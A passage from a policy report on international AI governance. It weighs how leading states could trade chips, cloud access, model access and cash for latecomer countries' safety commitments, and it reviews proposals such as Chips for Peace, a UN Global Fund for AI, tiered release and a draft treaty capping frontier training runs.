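| 22 months | 2.8 | 7.2 | None |
| 12 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
| 6 months | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 months | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 months | 8.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

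*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag is now about four months for general ability. In the example, shortening it from 22 months to four cuts the leaders' leverage by more than two thirds, and a country that would have accepted the rules for nothing now wants almost $1 million a year. The country starts to want payment when the lag falls below about six months.

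The result depends heavily on how quickly an older model loses value. For a tax office that writes routine letters, a model might take 48 months to lose half its value. Leaders' leverage over the office would then be only $2.7 million even with a 22-month lag, and $0.6 million with today's four-month lag. For a national cyber-defence agency, which has to keep up with attackers, a model might lose half its value in four months. Leaders would still have $5 million of leverage over the agency at today's lag.

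The example also assumes that a country outside the agreement can run or rent an open model. Many latecomers rent from American hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together AI. Washington could lower O by forbidding those companies to serve outsiders, though customers could move to Chinese hosts or run smaller models on their own machines.

### What only leaders can still offer

Leaders keep their leverage from chips even as the lag between models shrinks. Huawei has few chips to spare, so a country that wants a large cluster still has to deal with Washington. But how leaders supply the computing power matters as much as the amount. Renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 costs about $2.2 million a year. If leaders give a country the chips, it can leave the agreement and keep them, so they are worth $2.2 million a year to it whether it stays or leaves. After delivery,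 and until the chips become obsolete, the gift gives the country no reason to stay. If leaders instead pay for the same chips in a foreign data centre, they can stop paying when the country breaks the rules, so the full $2.2 million a year gives the country a reason to stay.

Early access to the strongest models is valuable to government cyber-response teams, which have no equal substitute until an open model catches up. Leaders can also teach people how to test models, and they can promise not to cut off a customer without notice. Such a promise is easy to make, and even members of the American-led Pax Silica group want one, but its value depends on the leader's reputation for keeping it.

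Some of these offers reduce danger even without conditions. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite position data with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit would hurt everyone. Helping a poor country's hospitals fix software flaws also protects others, since criminals can use a hacked hospital's computers to attack other targets. Leaders who withhold that help until a country signs a safety commitment would also lose protection for their own countries.

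### Sharing resources, models or income

Governments could pool chips, as European countries pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues prefer these options to building chip factories, which require expertise that few countries have. A cloud company could also classify its customers' workloads and look for signs of high-risk model training. Sunbird's local models would easily pass such a check. However, the company would see more of its customers' activity, and a developer who disliked that could rent chips elsewhere.

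Computing power helps little without people who can use it. Brazil faced a similar problem when it had the right to make an AIDS drug but not the know-how. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A training programme whose best graduates move to California may help the leading AI countries more than it helps India. The usual remedy is to fund research jobs at home as well as training.

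Structured access means using a closed model on its developer's terms. It is safer than publishing the same model's weights. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that could buy or build models and distribute them to people the market neglects.

AI access has a weakness as a reward for joining a safety agreement, because most latecomers already have it. In January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT. To make access a benefit of membership, OpenAI and its rivals would have to withdraw it from non-members, who could then turn to the Chinese developer Moonshot.

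A discount would be a more useful offer. A year of ChatGPT at $20 a month costs at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Charging less in poorer countries, as film-streaming companies already do, would help, but customers in rich countries could use virtual private networks to get the lower price. Public subsidies have so far been small. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI.

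Cash is the most flexible gift, and its value to the recipient does not fall when open models improve. Under one plan, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Another plan would have a public body buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Companies have little reason to make a promise like the Windfall Clause and some reason to escape it later. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, but by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, reporters had found that it planned to drop the cap to attract investment.

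Governments also have a poor record on giving. The UN's target for foreign aid is 0.7 per cent of national income, and only five of 31 rich countries exceeded it in 2023. TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, requires rich countries to encourage technology transfer to the least developed ones, but this has produced lists of programmes and little evidence that recipients gained new abilities. A latecomer offered future income for accepting a safety rule now should therefore discount the promise heavily.

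### Chips for Peace

The fullest plan for an exchange is *Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI. It proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and using export controls to stop non-members from undermining the agreement. The controls would start with chips and could extend to cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

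Countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and poorer members would help design the benefits from the start. They might choose subsidised models, help with local adaptation, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Each government would write the common safety standards into its own law. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, its supply of frontier hardware and software.

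Joining would place almost no burden on Malawi, because it has no frontier developer to regulate. But Malawi buys hardly any advanced chips, so it also has little to fear from losing them. It would join for the benefits, and O'Keefe does not specify how large these would be. The Emirates want chips badly enough to accept conditions, as the Emirati company G42 did, but the rules might one day restrict models they want to train. For a country like Malaysia, through which smugglers seem to move chips to China, the main burden would be policing its own traders.

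O'Keefe wrote before Chinese open models came so close to the frontier. His plan relies on the United States and its allies contributing more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. That share still gives them great power over who can train a frontier model, but much less over who can use one, because Moonshot and Z.ai would be publishing weights outside the agreement.

He foresees rival offers from China with fewer conditions, and says that benefits would have to be ambitious to compete. He also warns that a recipient might leave with chips or model weights that other members had given it. India's use of the Canadian CIRUS reactor supports the warning. Renting out computing power would reduce this risk, but copied weights could not be recovered.

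### The Global Fund for AI

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". It proposes a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help countries in the lowest tier reach the next within two to four years. To move up, these countries would need some computing power, data, skilled people, reusable models and a national strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least-developed countries had no such strategy.

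Ninety-two UN members are classed as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. If the fund divided its money equally among them over four years, each would get between $2.7 million and $8.2 million a year. The lower figure is slightly more than the cost of renting 64 chips, so the fund could pay for a modest start but not much hardware. The United Nations' model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year.

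Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money, and all contributions would be voluntary. The report suggests that technology companies could also donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. A charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, so the idea is plausible, but raising $3 billion this way could take many years.

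Bonds offer better protection against broken promises. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sold bonds against those pledges, so Gavi got the money at once and nearly doubled its funding over the first five years. A similar bond for AI would make it harder for donors to withdraw. Creditors could also cancel a poor country's debts if it invested the same amount in AI. A creditor's leverage depends on how much the country owes, so a better model from Moonshot does not weaken that leverage.

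The fund would pay countries as they reached agreed targets, but those targets concern capacity, and the plan does not require any specific safety measure. Nearly every poor country would gain by joining, and none would have to accept any restriction. Donors could add a condition, such as requiring a health ministry to test a model before using it with patients. The Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer suggests that payment can work when donors can count what they are paying for, such as converted factories. AI targets are easier to meet on paper. The UN report praises a German training programme because over 87 per cent of its graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, but a strategy does not show that anyone in the ministry can tell a good model from a bad one.

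### Tiered release and local testing

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose deciding how openly to release each model based on tests of its risks. Developers would publish the weights if they had credible evidence that they could control the dangers, and would otherwise restrict access. At present, one company can openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish, because no common standard exists.

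A Ugandan translation service would lose very little under tiered release and would need little or no payment to accept it. A Brazilian software company that wants the best open programming model might lose a lot, because models that are good at programming tend to be good at hacking too. Leaders could compensate such companies with cheap access to closed models.

The agreement that matters, though, is with the developers that publish model weights. If only American developers held weights back while Moonshot published everything, the rule would mainly win customers for Moonshot. Licences are no substitute for an agreement, since Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use and Chinese army researchers used the model anyway. Tests also have to allow for further training after release, because users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it.

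Latecomers' own testers could help decide which models are safe for whom. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI found in November 2026 that test sets written with native speakers let a country check a model in the languages its citizens use. Sunbird has already done this for translation in 31 languages.

This help meets the participation condition without any threat, because a country gains a useful skill and gives up nothing. It makes later promises of restraint easier to check, though it does not secure one. It carries less risk than giving away chips or weights, although leaders would have to keep their most sensitive tests for hacking and biological weapons within a small group.

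### A treaty to halt the most advanced training

Proposals for an AI counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how governments could use control over computing power to run such arrangements and how they could encourage countries to take part. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require an international authority to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries could keep using existing AI.

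The treaty would barely affect most local models. An H200 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so Sunbird used no more than about 2 × 10^20 operations to adapt its larger model, about 2 per cent of the monitoring threshold. By the same method, the larger SEA-LION run took up to 2 × 10^22 operations, but real chips work well below their maximum speed, so it falls close to the threshold.

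The limit on hardware is stricter. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. AI Singapore used 32 chips and Sunbird used eight. Sixteen H100s have slightly too little memory to hold Kimi K3's weights, although newer chips with more memory could hold them. A ministry that bought its own cluster above this limit to escape foreign supervision would therefore have to accept inspectors.

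An agreement between Washington and Beijing would bring the largest outside supplier into the treaty. Latecomers could still use old open models, but nobody could lawfully publish much better ones. The halt would also weaken one of the leaders' inducements, though. Downloaded models would stop falling further behind the frontier, so a country that already has a good one would gain less from access to the leaders' models. Leaders would have to rely more on computing power, security guarantees and sanctions, all of which the draft includes in some form.

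Verification depends on the scale of frontier training, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inspectors can look for large sites, track new chips from the few factories that make them, and check power use and shipping records. They cannot prove a government has deleted a model, because a copy fits on ordinary storage. A halt therefore works best before anyone has trained the model it is meant to prevent.

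The limits would also become less effective over time. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall under the 10^24 limit after 14 months to just over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research, which would be harder to check. Researchers could move to a country that refused inspectors, and some latecomer might offer to host them.

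Sharing compute can make a treaty harder to monitor. If leading states spread chips widely to win support for a treaty, inspectors will have more places to watch, and governments that expect a cap may stockpile chips before it takes effect. Barnett considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A treaty that rewards latecomers with computing power would do better to reserve time for them in large monitored data centres than to send them chips.

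### Dependence and unequal duties

Monitored data centres and cloud accounts solve the leaders' problem by letting them cut off access, but this power is a problem for latecomers. Dennis and colleagues warn that leaders could end a programme on which a country had come to rely, leaving it worse off than if the programme had never started. Leaders might also add conditions unrelated to safety, such as using only one company's cloud or not building a competing model. Under the Kyoto Protocol, many projects that transferred green technology came with patent and licensing terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

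Leading states must be able to withdraw access if it is to reward continued compliance, so no agreement can fully prevent them from using that power for other ends. An agreement could still limit the conditions to a published list of safety duties, require notice before any cut-off and let an independent panel decide whether a country had broken the rules. Several suppliers could share the obligation to provide access, so that a dispute with one government would not shut down another country's clinics. A leading state that refused such terms would show that it wanted influence over more than safety.

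A more basic objection is that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, as the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Their opening example is the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century while mothers and babies died. If people have such a claim, their government's refusal to sign a treaty seems a poor reason to deny them an AI medical assistant.

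Their argument from human rights is strongest where a technology is the best practical way to meet a basic need. They accept that AI may not yet be necessary for most of its ordinary uses, and they think governments should restrict uses that threaten human rights. Their argument therefore counts much more against conditions on access to AI for crop advice and health care than against conditions on access to a model that can break into networks.

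The NPT shows the problem with countries asking others for restraint they don't practise themselves. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may go easy on their leading companies or develop frontier AI for their own security agencies, and that they will find it harder to regulate themselves than private firms. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to found an agreement that would bind it.

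Scher and colleagues' draft is fairer in this respect, since its training ban would restrict American and Chinese developers most. But those two governments would be the only initial members of its executive council, so latecomers would have to trust them not to relax the limits for themselves. The council would be small because a larger one would be slower to change the rules.

### Competing offers and the danger of spreading AI

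Rivalry between leading AI states makes it more expensive to attach safety conditions to AI access. If Beijing gave a latecomer $1 million a year of computing power with no safety rules, staying outside an American agreement would be worth $1 million more a year to that country, and Washington would have to raise its offer by the same amount to win it back. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that this rivalry already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Latecomers gain because they can bargain for more, but other countries may lose if a dropped condition would have kept a dangerous model from criminals.

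The solution would be for both governments to compete on price but attach the same few minimum safety duties. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, which could be a basis for this because "controlled" leaves room for conditions. However, the precedent they cite, the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, has a weak record.

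Access can also encourage the racing that leading states want to prevent. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology with a lagging state narrows the gap and tempts it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. This is a realistic worry about a rich state with chips and engineers, perhaps the Emirates or India. It hardly applies to Malawi, which could not enter the race with any gift leaders are likely to make. Leaders could therefore be generous to poor states with models, training and cloud time, and reserve stricter conditions for large transfers of chips and for know-how about training frontier models.

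### What has money or members in 2026

The plans that have advanced furthest require the fewest safety commitments. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has at least 37 signatories and imposes no known safety duties on them. India subsidises a national pool of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide structured access when they sell closed models, but customers accept the company's terms and their governments make no commitments. A few latecomer states belong to the network of testing institutes, but the network has no large programme to train testers in the others.

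The Global Fund for AI was still a target in February 2026, when António Guterres called for $3 billion at the New Delhi summit (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Governments had responded to his separate call for a network to exchange training and expertise, according to the speech published by UN India. African countries may see money sooner from AI 10 Billion, run by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme. It is starting in five countries and has a fundraising target of at least $1 billion, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026).

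Chips for Peace, a common standard for tiered release and the treaty to halt superintelligence remain proposals. They would also require the most from the United States and China. A smaller exchange would be easier to start. A donor could offer a health ministry a year of cloud computing and two trained testers if the ministry agreed to publish the testers' findings.
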